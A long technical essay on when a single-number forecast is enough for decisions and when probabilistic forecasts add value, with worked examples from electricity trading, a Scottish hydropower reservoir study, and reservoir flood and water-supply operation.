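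The mean is enough for quadratic costs, and Cristian, Harsha and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient End-to-End Learning for Decision-Making* that it is also enough whenever the cost is proportional to the unknown quantity. For example, a driver who wants the shortest average journey needs only the mean travel time on each road. The best decision can also depend only on the mean without being equal to it, as with the quadratic revenue formula that Browell, van der Meer and colleagues (2025), in *The Hybrid Renewable Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition 2024*, used to score electricity bids.

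Herbert Simon extended the result to sequences of decisions in 1956, and Theil (1957), in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, showed when the best first action is the one that would be best if every uncertain quantity equalled its mean. Hansen and Sargent (2004), in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, set out the usual conditions: costs are quadratic, each period's situation depends linearly on the previous one and on the action taken, and the random shocks are normally distributed. Under these conditions, the user can plan as if the forecasts were certain, take the first step, and plan again when new forecasts arrive.

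QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence* checks this with a small example. Random shocks move a quantity away from its target, and a controller pushes it back each period. The loss is the square of the deviation plus the square of the push. With the example's numbers, the best push removes about 52% of the current deviation, whether the shocks have a standard deviation of 0 or 3. Shocks with a larger variance add more to the loss, but they don't change the fraction the controller should remove.

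The controller also has to trust the model. Hansen and Sargent show that a controller who wants a decision to hold up even if the model is somewhat wrong can still plan on a single forecast, but has to tilt it towards the bad cases. The size of the shocks then affects the decision.

Kinks, limits and thresholds all break certainty equivalence. The generating company's cost has a kink at zero error, where promising one more MWh stops saving £10 and starts costing £40. A reservoir's capacity is a limit. Suppose it has room for 5 GWh and the inflow is equally likely to be 2 or 8 GWh. The mean inflow of 5 GWh just fits, so a plan based on it allows for no spill, yet the reservoir will spill 1.5 GWh on average. The top of a river bank is a threshold. A plan based on a mean river level well below it allows for no damage, even if there is a 20% chance of a flood.

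If costs are symmetric, the harm from acting on the mean may still be limited. *Certainty equivalence* (2024), a chapter of online notes, proves that when the cost is the distance between the decision and the outcome, the average cost of acting on the mean is never more than three times the minimum. It also shows that the cost can come close to this limit. Suppose a user must choose either −1 or 1, and the outcome has a 90% chance of being −1 and a 10% chance of being 9. The mean is 0, which gives no reason to prefer either choice, but choosing −1 costs 1.0 on average and choosing 1 costs 2.6. There is no such limit when costs are asymmetric, as the earlier formula for normal outcomes implies.

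Reservoirs tend to violate the conditions under which a single number is enough, because they can fill up or run dry. For a range of hypothetical reservoirs, *Limitations of Deterministic Optimization Applied to Reservoir Operations* (1999) compared policies that treated inflow forecasts as certain with policies that used probabilities. The deterministic policies cost more on average and much more in extreme events. The gap was largest for reservoirs with little storage and for costs that were not quadratic, and it remained when the forecasts were fairly accurate.

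### A number tailored to one user

A forecaster who knows the generating company's costs can publish the 0.2 quantile, 83 MWh, instead of the mean. The company can then promise 83 MWh as if the forecast were certain, and do as well as it would with the whole distribution.

Cristian and colleagues prove that in a large class of problems, which they call loss-type, any distribution can be replaced by a single forecast that leads to the same decision. In these problems, the decision and the outcome are the same kind of quantity, and the best decision for a known outcome is to match it. Let $d$ be the decision with the lowest expected cost under the distribution. If the forecaster announces $d$, a user who believes the forecast will match it by choosing $d$.

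They regard this as a major practical advantage. A model that predicts one number has far fewer parameters to fit, and the user solves a problem with one outcome instead of thousands, which can be much easier.

The forecaster can find $d$ without writing down a distribution. In value-oriented forecasting, the forecaster fits the model to minimise the cost of the decisions that follow from its forecasts, instead of the usual squared error. The training program makes a forecast for each past day, works out what the user would have done with it and what that would have cost given the actual outcome, and adjusts the model to reduce the total cost. For the generating company, this is the same as fitting the model with pinball loss at the 0.2 quantile.

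*Value-Oriented Forecast Combinations for Unit Commitment* (Ghazanfariharandi and Mieth, 2025) describes such forecasts as biased in a way that improves the decision without changing the form of the forecast or the decision procedure. This suits a grid operator whose scheduling software accepts only one value per hour.

*Learning-Augmented Power System Operations* (2025) tested the idea on a power system with solar generation. A forecaster trained on operating cost tended to predict too little renewable output, because a shortfall requires expensive last-minute corrections. It was less accurate than a forecaster trained for accuracy, but cut operating costs by 3.5% in one version of the scheduling problem and by 2.0% in another. The gains were larger in summer, when there was more solar power to forecast.

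For a battery, the cost of a forecast error also depends on how full the battery is at the time. An unexpected surplus of wind power matters little if the battery is half empty, but a full battery can't absorb it. *Frequency-Calibrated Decision-Focused Learning for BESS Dispatch Under Renewable Uncertainty* (2026) argues for training on the realised cost of battery decisions because standard error measures score each hour separately and miss such effects.

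The results for solar power show that a tailored single-value forecast can outperform an accurate one. The comparison was between two single-value forecasts, so it doesn't show that a tailored one can outperform a probabilistic forecast. If the premises in the previous section hold, the tailored forecast can at best match the probabilistic one.

The tailored number also depends on probabilistic information. In Cristian and colleagues' proof, the forecaster finds $d$ by solving the problem with the full distribution. Value-oriented training finds the number by learning from many past outcomes how low a promise has to be for output to fall short on only 20% of days. If the forecaster tells the company that 83 MWh is the 0.2 quantile, the company has received a small part of a probabilistic forecast.

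A number tailored to one user can harm another, such as a buyer with the opposite costs. Wen and Pinson (2025), in *Value-oriented forecast reconciliation for renewables in electricity markets*, examine a milder version of this conflict, in which a manager sells power for several wind farms that must all agree on one consistent set of forecasts. Adjusting the forecasts to reduce the total error can raise costs for some members of the group. Wen and Pinson therefore choose the adjustment by a bargaining rule that requires every member to gain on average.

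The number also goes out of date when prices change. Suppose the cost of a shortfall drops from £40 to £10 per MWh, the same as the cost of a surplus. The company should now promise the median, 100 MWh, at an expected cost of £160. If it keeps promising 83 MWh, its expected cost will be £213. It can't correct the old number without knowing the standard deviation, whereas a company with the whole distribution could read off a different quantile. Wen and Pinson note that earlier methods for wind trading were trained on long-run average penalties, so their forecasts can also go out of date. Their own method includes past prices among its inputs so that the forecasts can adapt.

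These objections are not serious for a company that makes its own forecasts, knows its costs and retrains often, but they matter much more for a public forecast with thousands of users.

More basically, some good decisions are not the best response to any single outcome. Suppose a storm may force a wind farm to shut down tomorrow, and the grid operator has three options with these invented costs, in thousands of pounds.

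| Option | No storm | Storm | Expected cost at a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on the wind farm | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Start a large, slow power station | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Keep a small gas unit on standby | 20 | 70 | 45 |

An operator who believes a forecast of "no storm" will rely on the wind farm, and one who believes "storm" will start the power station. Neither forecast leads the operator to put the gas unit on standby, although that is the cheapest option when the chance of a storm is between 40% and 80%. The problem is not loss-type, because standby doesn't match either outcome.

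Werner, Morales and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario Reduction for the Two-Stage Stochastic Unit Commitment Problem*, measured how much relying on a single scenario can raise costs when an operator chooses which power stations to switch on a day ahead. Their test system had 32 conventional generators and six wind farms, with 200 wind scenarios. They looked for the one scenario that would lead to the best decisions if the operator treated it as certain. Even with that scenario, the expected cost was often about 10% higher than with all 200. With five well-chosen scenarios, it was around 2% higher.

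An artificial scenario outside the 200 might have done better than the best of them. But even to find the best of the 200, Werner and colleagues had to solve a separate scheduling problem for each scenario, then test each schedule against all the other scenarios. An operator who can do this already has the probabilistic forecast and has used it to choose the single scenario.

### A safety margin learned from past errors

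A user with only a deterministic forecast can estimate a margin from past errors. The generating company could record how far its output was above or below each forecast, sort the last 100 errors from lowest to highest, and add the 20th, which will usually be negative, to the next forecast. This requires no probabilities from the forecaster and no assumption about the shape of the error distribution.

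Suppose the company has two equally common kinds of day. The forecast mean is 100 MWh on both, but the standard deviation is 20 MWh on unsettled days and 5 MWh on calm days. The deterministic forecast is the same for both. As before, a shortfall costs £40 per MWh and a surplus £10.

| Promise | Unsettled day | Calm day | Average expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast mean, no margin | £399 | £100 | £249 |
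| Best fixed margin, 8 MWh below the mean | £310 | £86 | £198 |
| Margin that follows the spread, 17 or 4 MWh | £280 | £70 | £175 |

The fixed margin saves £51 of the possible £74, or about 69%. The company can also estimate the margin fairly quickly. With 100 past errors, the estimate would typically be about 2 MWh away from the ideal 8 MWh, which would add only about £2 a day to the company's costs.

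The fixed margin is too small on unsettled days and too large on calm ones. Output falls short of the promised amount on 34% of unsettled days and 5% of calm days. Together these average out to the intended 20%, so checking only the overall rate would not reveal the problem.

Suppose a company learned its margin during an unsettled period and subtracted 17 MWh on calm days too. It would pay £168 on each calm day, compared with £100 if it used no margin. Christoffersen and Diebold identified this danger of constant adjustments.

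The share of the saving that a fixed margin captures depends on how much the spread varies. In the next table, the two standard deviations always average 12.5 MWh, so acting on the mean costs £249 throughout and a margin that follows the spread costs £175.

| Standard deviations (MWh) | Best fixed margin (MWh) | Expected cost with that margin | Share of the possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 and 12.5 | 10.5 | £175 | 100% |
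| 15 and 10 | 10.2 | £177 | 97% |
| 20 and 5 | 8.0 | £198 | 69% |
| 24 and 1 | 6.1 | £232 | 24% |

If the uncertainty is much the same every day, the company can set its margin from its own records of past errors, and paying for a probabilistic forecast would gain it almost nothing. A probabilistic forecast adds most when the uncertainty varies a lot from day to day and the user can't easily see the variation. A company that could recognise unsettled days from the season or the weather map could record errors separately for settled and unsettled days. It could then learn to use a margin of 17 MWh on unsettled days and 4 MWh on settled ones without a probabilistic forecast.

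*The Operational Value of Spatial Dependence in Renewable Forecast Scenarios* (2026) models a power grid with a safety margin that widens with the forecast's spread. The schedule is based on the mean renewable output minus one standard deviation, because each unit of shortfall costs 80 and each unit of unused output costs 5. The study kept the margin at one standard deviation even when it raised the shortfall cost as high as 160. In a real system, the number of standard deviations would need to grow with the shortfall cost, unless training on cost had already shifted the forecasts to compensate.

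### When the decision would be the same anyway

Probabilities have no value to a user who would do the same thing whatever they were. Suppose the invented reservoir operator's turbines could pass only 3 GWh a week. The median, the mean and the 0.8 quantile of the ten runs are all higher than that, so the operator would release 3 GWh whichever one it used. The spread would still matter to anyone deciding whether to buy a larger turbine. Users can often check in advance whether any plausible forecast would change their plan.

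The Manantali reservoir in the Senegal River basin may be a real case in which a single number is enough. Affognon and colleagues found no detectable benefit there from allowing for random inflows. The policy that allowed for them cost an average of $334,746 a year, and its deterministic equivalent cost $334,739. The 95% interval for the difference of about $8 ran from a saving of $58 to an extra cost of $55. The two policies also left almost identical amounts of demand unmet.

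However, the simulations were a weak test of the more sophisticated policy. The 0.1 quantile of inflow in the scenarios was wrong by about 104%, and holding back water should help most in dry spells. The amount of storage may matter too. An earlier summary of the project reported a 9.6% gain from allowing for random inflows when the reservoir could hold six times the mean monthly inflow. Affognon and colleagues treat that figure with caution, and it conflicts with the 1999 study of hypothetical reservoirs, in which the potential gain was largest for small reservoirs.

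### When the decision is cheap to revise

So far, the generating company has been unable to change its first promise. Suppose now that it can raise or lower the promise shortly before delivery for a fee of £1 per MWh of change, and that by then the standard deviation of its forecast has fallen from 20 MWh to 5 MWh.

The deterministic forecast is good enough for the first promise, because an error there now costs the company little more than the fee, which is the same in both directions. The best first promise rises from 83 MWh to about 96 MWh. Promising the mean of 100 MWh would cost about 40p a day more than the best promise, compared with £119 a day more without the chance to revise. The cautious promise of 83 MWh is now worse than the mean, costing about £3 a day more than the best promise.

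The full penalties apply to whatever error remains, so the final promise still needs the calm-day margin of about 4 MWh, which saves £30 a day. A forecaster with limited resources would therefore do better to describe the uncertainty in the last forecast before the deadline than in the first.

The fee may not stay at £1. If every wind farm in the region has made the same error, they will all want to buy or sell at the same time, and revising will be expensive on the days when the company most needs to do it.

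Reservoir operators also revise their plans. Datta and Burges (1984) modelled a reservoir whose operators used single-valued inflow forecasts and replanned each period from the actual storage. The reservoir's performance still depended on forecast quality. Replanning can correct later releases, but it can't recover water that has already spilled.

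## A Scottish hydropower reservoir: one forecast in two formats

Graham and colleagues made a probabilistic forecast of inflow to a reservoir in Scotland and used the median as the deterministic forecast. They then calculated how much an operator following each forecast would have earned over ten years.

The preprint dates from 2021, and *Meteorological Applications* published the final version in February 2022. The final version calls the deterministic forecast a "point" forecast and has slightly different accuracy scores, but the financial results are identical.

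### The reservoir

The large reservoir is in the northwest Highlands, surrounded by steep, treeless hillsides. To keep the site anonymous, the researchers published its inflow only as a multiple of the annual average. They worked out the inflow from hourly records of water level and power generation for 2009 to 2019. They used the power output to calculate how much water went through the turbines, then added the change in stored water and the water that the operator must by law release for fish and other wildlife.

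Rain reaches this reservoir quickly. Daily inflow correlates most strongly with rain on the same day (0.76), and the correlation between weekly averages is 0.90. The catchment stores little water as snow or in the soil, so the inflow forecast depends almost entirely on the rainfall forecast.

The inflow record came from SSE Renewables, which has 1,459 MW of hydropower in Scotland. The same four researchers describe its forecasting practice in a case study for *Advances in the application and utility of subseasonal to seasonal predictions* (White, 2021). SSE's operators use deterministic inflow forecasts for the next two weeks and an expert meteorologist's outlook for the weeks after that.

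### From eleven weather runs to a distribution

The researchers used ECMWF forecasts for past dates, with two forecasts a week. Each forecast had 11 ensemble members and reached 46 days ahead. The researchers converted each member's rainfall into inflow with a straight-line regression. They fitted the line to first-week forecasts only and used it at every lead time, because lines fitted to later weeks predicted close to average inflow whatever the rainfall, which made the ensemble members unrealistically similar. To test each year fairly, they fitted the line without data from that year or the next.

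The 11 inflows were still too close together, and the real inflow often fell near or beyond the edge of their range. The researchers corrected this by fitting a skewed probability distribution to each forecast. Its shape depended on the mean of the 11 inflows, the average difference between them, the share at or below zero, and the time of year. They did this separately for each of the next six weeks and for averages over the first two, three, four, five and six weeks.

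The skill score measures how much the forecast improved on the continuous ranked probability score of the full climatological distribution. A score of 0 means no improvement and 1 means a perfect forecast. The correction raised the first-week score from 0.22 to 0.36. Week 2 scored about 0.15, and weeks 3 to 6 scored only 0.01 to 0.04. Averages over longer periods were easier to predict, with scores of 0.19 for the first four weeks and 0.15 for all six, mostly because of skill in the first two weeks. In the preprint, the uncorrected first-week score is 0.25, and the correction helps most in week 3 instead of week 1.

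The forecasts were better in winter, when the reservoir is usually fullest and most likely to spill. In summer they had no significant skill after week 2, and they missed the high inflows of 2011. Their probabilities still matched observed frequencies well, and this reliability declined little from week 1 to week 4. So two premises of the earlier proof hold here, at least approximately: the probabilities are reliable, and anyone who has them can compute the deterministic forecast.

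### The cost model

Graham and colleagues calculated the value of the forecasts with a version of the newsvendor problem in which the operator tries to keep the reservoir at a target level. They mainly varied the price differential, the peak price of electricity minus the off-peak price.

Costs arise in two stages. The operator first decides how far to depart from the usual generation for the period. Once the actual inflow is known, the model adds a charge for any large mismatch between inflow and generation. The allowances below are percentages of usual generation.

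| Stage | Free allowance | Charge beyond the allowance |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Generate more than usual | 20% | Price differential |
| 1. Generate less than usual | 20% | Half the price differential |
| 2. Inflow exceeds generation | 20% | Price differential |
| 2. Inflow falls short of generation | 50% | Half the price differential |

In the model, the operator can sell the first 20% of extra generation at the peak price, for example by running the turbines for 12 hours a day instead of 10, so there is no charge for it. Any more sells at the off-peak price. The charge for generating less is half as large because half of the stored water is assumed to sell later at the peak price. The allowance for a shortfall in inflow is larger than the one for a surplus because a low reservoir has more room for future rain.

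Spilled water costs the full peak price. In stage 1, this cost applies to any release beyond what the turbines can use running day and night. In stage 2, it applies to the part of a surplus above that maximum.

An operator with the probabilistic forecast chooses the generation that minimises the stage 1 cost plus the expected stage 2 cost. An operator with the deterministic forecast makes the same calculation but treats the median as certain.

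### One wet week by hand

Suppose a reservoir usually generates 1,000 MWh a week by running its turbines for 12 hours a day, so it could generate at most 2,000 MWh. The peak price is £50 and the off-peak price is £40, a differential of £10. The forecast gives a 25% chance of 1,000 MWh of inflow, a 50% chance of 1,400 MWh and a 25% chance of 3,800 MWh. These numbers are invented, but the charges follow the study's rules.

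The median forecast is 1,400 MWh. An operator who treats it as certain will generate 1,200 MWh, using the free 20% in stage 1 and leaving a surplus of 200 MWh, which is free in stage 2. The expected cost then appears to be zero. An operator who uses the whole distribution will generate 1,800 MWh.

| Inflow | Chance | Cost of generating 1,200 MWh | Cost of generating 1,800 MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 MWh | 25% | £0 | £7,500 |
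| 1,400 MWh | 50% | £0 | £6,000 |
| 3,800 MWh | 25% | £48,000 | £24,000 |
| Expected cost | | £12,000 | £10,875 |

The £48,000 comes from a surplus of 2,600 MWh. The first 200 MWh cost nothing, selling the next 1,800 MWh off-peak costs £18,000, and spilling the last 600 MWh costs £30,000. Generating 1,800 MWh prevents the spill but costs £6,000 in stage 1, whatever the weather. If only 1,000 MWh arrive, the operator also pays £1,500 for drawing the reservoir down too far.

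This operator saves £1,125 by using the probabilities, or about £1.13 per MWh of usual generation. The next table repeats the calculation for other differentials, with the peak price still at £50. It also includes an operator who has only a climatological median near 1,000 MWh and keeps to the usual plan.

| Price differential | Usual plan, 1,000 MWh | Median, 1,200 MWh | Whole distribution | Best generation |
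|---|---|---|---|---|
| £5 | £12,750 | £9,750 | £5,438 | 1,800 MWh |
| £10 | £15,500 | £12,000 | £10,875 | 1,800 MWh |
| £20 | £21,000 | £16,500 | £16,500 | 1,200 MWh |
| £60 | £43,000 | £34,500 | £34,500 | 1,200 MWh |

For this week, the distribution changes the decision only when the differential is below £12.50. Above that, preventing a spill with a 25% chance costs more than it saves, so the median leads to the right decision.

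### What the study found

The probabilistic forecasts beat the climatological median at all 11 forecast periods when gains are averaged over differentials from £5 to £100 per MWh.

| Forecast period | Gain over the climatological median |
|---|---|
| Week 2 | £2.20 per MWh |
| Week 6 | £1.40 per MWh |
| Average of weeks 1–2 | £2.70 per MWh |
| Average of weeks 1–6 | £1.10 per MWh |

The gain for week 2 is 4.4% of the £50 peak price. The six-week average has the smallest gain in the table, yet operators using it earned the most per MWh overall. Inflow varies less over six weeks than over one, so even the climatological median does fairly well, which leaves less to gain.

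The deterministic forecasts were consistently worth less than the probabilistic ones. They were worth most when the differential was below £20. At higher differentials, the operator would in some cases have earned more by using the climatological median, even with the forecast for week 2. The researchers put it more strongly in their case study for White, writing that from week 2 onwards the deterministic forecasts "often resulted in poor operational decisions" and cost more than climatology.

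By contrast, the gain from the probabilistic forecasts was largest when the differential was below £20 or above £60.

### Does the median fail because it hides unlikely disasters?

Graham and colleagues attribute the results to the "high-cost, low-probability outcomes" that a single-number forecast leaves out. They argue that these outcomes matter more as the differential rises, and they give spills as an example in the preprint. The median forecast for the wet week above does leave out an expensive spill, but the cost rules imply that this problem is worst when the differential is low.

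If a spill is the only risk, the cost-loss ratio is the differential divided by £50. Generating early is then worthwhile when the chance of a spill exceeds 10% at a differential of £5, or 50% at £25. At differentials above £50, it is never worthwhile. An operator who trusts the median generates early only when a spill is more likely than not, which is too cautious when the differential is above £25 and not cautious enough when it is below.

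The total cost of any fixed set of decisions shows what must have gone wrong at high differentials. Let $D$ be the differential and $S$ the amount of water spilled, in MWh. Let $X$ be the number of MWh that incur the differential, with those charged at half price counted as half. Then

$$\text{total cost} = D\,X + 50\,S$$

An operator who believes a single number has no reason to change decisions as the differential rises from £5 to just under £50. Off-peak sales now and off-peak sales later become more expensive at the same rate, and preventing a spill that seems certain is always worthwhile. If $X_m$ and $S_m$ are the totals for the forecast median, and $X_c$ and $S_c$ those for the climatological median, the gain from using the forecast is

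$$50\,(S_c - S_m) - D\,(X_m - X_c)$$

This is a straight line in $D$. It can slope downwards, as the study's results suggest, only if $X_m$ is larger than $X_c$. The forecast median must therefore have led to more off-peak sales, or more water held back or drawn down at a cost, than the climatological median did. Extra spills alone would have reduced the forecast median's value by the same amount at every differential.

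This could happen, for example, if the operator acts too early. Suppose there is a 55% chance of 2,000 MWh of inflow and a 45% chance of 1,000 MWh, so the median is 2,000 MWh. If the operator treats the median as certain, generating 1,800 MWh now and generating 1,200 MWh now both appear to cost £6,000 at a price differential of £10 per MWh, because an extra 600 MWh would have to be sold off-peak either way. But the two choices have very different expected costs under the real probabilities.

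| Generation | Expected cost at a £10 differential |
|---|---|
| 1,000 MWh (usual plan) | £4,400 |
| 1,200 MWh | £3,300 |
| 1,800 MWh | £6,675 |

Waiting is better because the extra water may never arrive. The median does not show the 45% chance of ordinary inflow this week, though it leaves out no disastrous outcome. An operator who acts early on the median pays £2,275 more than one who ignores the forecast, and this loss grows in proportion to the differential.

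The study's supplement gives the cost rules but not how the model chooses between decisions with the same estimated cost. If the model matches generation to the forecast to keep the reservoir at its target level, deterministic forecasts will often trigger needless off-peak sales. If it waits, these sales will happen much less often. Some of the harm the study attributes to the forecast format could therefore come from an arbitrary choice in the software.

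The researchers' explanation could still be partly right. An operator might cut generation because the median is low, then have to sell a large surplus off-peak after an unexpectedly wet week. That would also raise $X_m$. The researchers would need to report the stage 1 and stage 2 costs separately to show which mistake was more common.

### Why the gain is largest at both ends

The formula for total cost also explains the odd pattern in the probabilistic results. The cost of each possible set of decisions rises in a straight line with the differential. An operator with reliable probabilities chooses the set with the lowest expected cost at the current differential, so the operator's expected cost rises less and less steeply. The operator with the climatological median keeps the same set of decisions at every differential, and the supplement reports that this operator's revenue did fall in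 nearly a straight line.

In the first wet week, planning with the distribution saves £7,313 compared with the usual plan at a differential of £5, £4,500 at £20 and £8,500 at £60. The saving is the gap between a straight line and a curve that flattens beneath it, so it must be largest at one end of the range of differentials and can be large at both.

When the price differential is low, the operator gains because preventing spills is cheap. The gain at high differentials in this example comes from using the free 20% of extra generation, because each MWh sold in advance at the peak price is one less to sell later at the lower off-peak price. The operator would have made the same free adjustment that week using the forecast median, so a large gain at high differentials doesn't by itself show that the operator needs probabilities.

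### How much of the gain came from the forecast?

The baseline was a single number, the climatological median, for the money results and the full climatological distribution for the skill scores. This difference matters because an operator can benefit from knowing the usual range of inflows even without a weather forecast.

The week 6 forecast improved on the climatological distribution by only about 1%, yet it was worth £1.40 per MWh. From week 2 to week 6, the skill score fell by more than 90%, but the gain fell by only 36%. The week 2 and week 6 forecasts both predict a one-week average, so their monetary baseline is essentially the same. Most of the week 6 gain probably came from replacing a median with a distribution, and very little from predicting the weather.

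If so, an operator could have gained roughly £1.40 per MWh from the historical distribution alone, and the week 2 forecast would have added about £0.80. This split is rough because the skill score averages over the whole distribution and could hide an improvement in the wet tail. Running the cost model on the historical distribution, which the researchers already had, would test the split directly.

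The study is therefore better evidence for the value of stating uncertainty than for that of forecasting six weeks ahead. An operator might get much of the benefit by analysing past inflow records in a spreadsheet.

Using the median as the single number matters too. The stage 2 rules penalise a surplus more than a shortfall, so a deterministic forecast of a higher quantile or the mean might have done better. The study shows that the median can be a poor guide under these rules, but it didn't test other single numbers or a safety margin learned from past errors.

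### Are the prices realistic?

The researchers kept the peak price at £50 per MWh and raised the differential by lowering the off-peak price, which becomes negative once the differential exceeds £50. At a differential of £100, the operator pays £50 for every MWh generated off-peak. That is £100 worse than selling it at the peak price, while spilling the water is only £50 worse. A real operator would prefer to let the water bypass the turbines, if the rules for the river allowed it, but the model still charges the full £100 for off-peak generation before it counts any water as spilled.

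More than half of the range from £5 to £100 lies above £50, so these cases strongly affect the average gains of £2.20 and £1.40. Graham and colleagues note that a large differential could also come from a higher peak price, and that relative changes in value are therefore more meaningful than absolute ones. But a higher peak price would also make spills more expensive. With a peak price of £150 and an off-peak price of £50, the differential is £100 and spilled water costs £150 per MWh, so preventing a likely spill would be worthwhile again.

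Negative prices are uncommon in Britain. Montel's *GB electricity market summary Q2 2026* (2026) reports 49 hours of negative prices from April to June, about 2% of the total. Modo Energy's *Battery skip rates in the Balancing Mechanism are worsening in 2026* (2026) gives 28 hours from June to August, down from 54 a year earlier, while the average daily peak price rose from £105 to £158 per MWh. Recent large differentials are therefore more likely to come from expensive peaks than from the negative off-peak prices in the model.

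A typical price differential may be much smaller than most of those the study tested. pv magazine's *How Britain became Europe's solar sink* (2026) puts the persistent gap between midday and evening prices at about £22 per MWh. That is just inside the study's middle range, where the gain from probabilistic forecasts was smaller than at either end. An operator facing that gap with a £50 peak price can probably expect less than £2.20 per MWh from the week 2 forecast.

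### From separate weeks to a real winter

The model treats each forecast separately, as if the reservoir started at its target level each time. In a real winter, wet weeks often follow one another, and a surplus from the first leaves less room for the second. The model can't show small errors adding up to a spill, so it may understate the value of an early warning. But it also doesn't include decisions revised partway through the forecast period, and revising them would reduce the cost of a poor first choice.

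The record also contains fewer independent tests than forecasts. Two forecasts a week for ten years make about 1,000 for each period, but ten years contain only about 87 separate six-week spells. The researchers estimated uncertainty by resampling the record 1,000 times. If they resampled individual forecasts instead of longer blocks, their error ranges for the six-week average will be too narrow.

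The user of the deterministic forecast also took it unusually literally, never adding a margin. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that operators and meteorologists probably already capture some of the gain through their awareness of the situation. For example, SSE's meteorologist could warn of a wet spell in time for the operators to use the free 20% of extra generation.

The financial gain from giving these operators formal probabilities could therefore be smaller than the difference between the two formats in the model. Measuring that gain would require a record of what the operators decided and what they knew at the time. The industry partners welcomed the results, but the case study for White concludes that the researchers, the operators and the company's own meteorologists would need to work more closely together to put the forecasts into operation.

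## Flood control and water supply: evidence from other reservoirs

The cost model for the Scottish reservoir treated each forecast period separately. But water the operator keeps this week is still there next week, when it may prevent a shortage or leave too little room for floodwater. The cost of a forecast error therefore depends on how full the reservoir is.

Suppose a reservoir holds 100 million cubic metres and supplies a town with 10 million a week. Next week's inflow is equally likely to be 5 million or 25 million, so the mean is 15 million.

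| Storage now (million m³) | After a dry week | After a wet week | If the mean inflow arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 85 | Full, with 5 spilled | 95 |
| 50 | 45 | 65 | 55 |
| 3 | Empty, with the town 2 short | 18 | 8 |

When the reservoir is half full, a forecast error in either direction does almost no harm. When it is nearly full, releasing too little risks a flood, while releasing too much wastes some water that the next storm may replace, so the operator should plan for a high quantile of inflow. When it is nearly empty, releasing too much is the more harmful error, and the operator should plan for a low quantile. An operator who planned for the mean inflow would expect neither a spill nor a shortage in any of the three cases.

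A forecaster could still tailor a single-number forecast to this operator, but would have to know the reservoir's level and change the quantile as the level rose or fell.

### Saving water for a month that may be dry

Suppose the reservoir holds 10 million cubic metres, the town needs 10 million a month, and no more rain will come this month. Next month's inflow is equally likely to be 0 or 20 million. The penalty for a shortage is the square of the share of demand that goes unmet, so it is 1 when no demand is met and 0.04 when supply falls 20% short. *Complex relationship between seasonal streamflow forecast skill and value in reservoir operations* (Turner, Bennett and colleagues, 2017) uses this penalty because one severe shortage usually does more damage than several mild ones.

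| Release this month (million m³) | Cost this month | Expected cost next month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 6.7 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.38 |

The mean inflow next month is 10 million, exactly what the town needs. An operator who treats that mean as certain has no reason to save water and releases all 10 million now. Holding back a third of that water is the best plan and cuts the expected cost by a third. The first operator can't correct the mistake by replanning next month, because the water will already be gone.

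For longer periods, operators can use a method called dynamic programming. Let $V_t(S)$ be the lowest expected cost from month $t$ onwards if the reservoir starts that month with storage $S$. If $Q$ is the inflow, $R$ the release and $c$ the cost of any shortage or flood this month, then

$$V_t(S) = \min_R\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,c(S, Q, R) + V_{t+1}(S + Q - R)\,]$$

with storage limited to the reservoir's capacity. The calculation starts at the last month and works backwards. At each step, it finds the best release for every possible level of storage, weighing this month's cost against the cost of starting the next month with less water, or with less room.

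The future cost $V_{t+1}$ is nearly flat when the reservoir is half full and rises steeply as it nears empty or full. An operator who replaces the inflow $Q$ with its mean evaluates this cost at only one storage level. If that level is on the flat part of the curve, the plan leaves out the costs of a possible flood or drought. Certainty equivalence fails in a reservoir for this reason, which helps explain why deterministic policies did worst in extreme events and where storage was small in Philbrick and Kitanidis's 1999 study of hypothetical reservoirs.

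### Counting ensemble members

Flood managers often can't put a price on a flood, but they may be able to agree on an acceptable chance of one. They can then use an ensemble forecast in a simple release rule. They add each member's inflow to the current storage, count the members that take the reservoir above its flood limit, and increase the release until the share of members above the limit is no greater than the agreed chance.

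Suppose the flood limit is 100 million cubic metres, the reservoir now holds 85 million, and a storm is due in five days. The ten members of an ensemble forecast predict inflows of 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11, 14, 18, 24 and 32 million.

| Release before the storm (million m³) | Members above the limit | Chance of crossing it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 30% |
| 3 | 2 | 20% |
| 9 | 1 | 10% |
| 17 | 0 | 0% |

If the managers accept a 10% chance of crossing the limit, they should release 9 million. The mean inflow of 13.1 million would bring the reservoir to 98.1 million, which is below the limit, so a manager who had only the mean would release nothing and unknowingly accept a 30% chance of crossing it.

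Operators may not have to start releasing water today. If the river below the dam can safely carry 3 million a day, releasing 9 million takes three days, so they can wait two days for a better forecast. A good rule can therefore allow a higher chance of flooding for a storm ten days away than for one arriving tomorrow. Turner and colleagues warn against choosing the fixed release schedule with the lowest average cost across all ensemble members. Such a schedule tends to be too cautious because it doesn't account for the operator's ability to revise it later.

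The acceptable chance of a flood also implies a cost for the flood relative to the water released. If released water is lost for good and crossing the limit has a fixed cost, 9 million cubic metres is the best of the four releases only if a flood costs as much as losing 60 to 80 million cubic metres of water. If a flood costs more, the managers should release 17 million. The same 10% tolerance would imply a different flood cost with a different ensemble, so a fixed tolerance won't always give the lowest expected cost.

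### When storage makes a good forecast unnecessary

Turner and colleagues tested how much forecast accuracy matters to different operators. They took inflow records for 1982 to 2010 from four sites in Australia and designed a hypothetical reservoir for each site, just large enough to meet demand in full in 95% of months. They then generated 1,000 sets of artificial forecasts, with errors ranging from none to very large. Each forecast gave a single value for each of the next 12 months.

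They used each set of forecasts in two simulations. In one, the operator tried to meet the demand for water, with the squared penalty described above. In the other, the operator tried to keep the reservoir 75% full, as a manager might for flood control, hydropower or recreation. They compared the total penalty with that of an operator who used no forecast and followed rules optimised on past inflows.

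Perfect forecasts cut the penalty by 40% to 60% for the supply operators and by 20% to 40% for the operators trying to hold a water level. But moderate forecast errors made the results for the supply operators very unpredictable. The table shows the range of reductions for forecasts with similar average errors.

| Site and size of error (scale of 0 to 1) | Meeting demand | Holding a level |
|---|---|---|
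| Burrinjuck, 0.2 | −5% to +40% | 24% to 26% |
| Serpentine, 0.3 | −50% to +50% | 5% to 15% |

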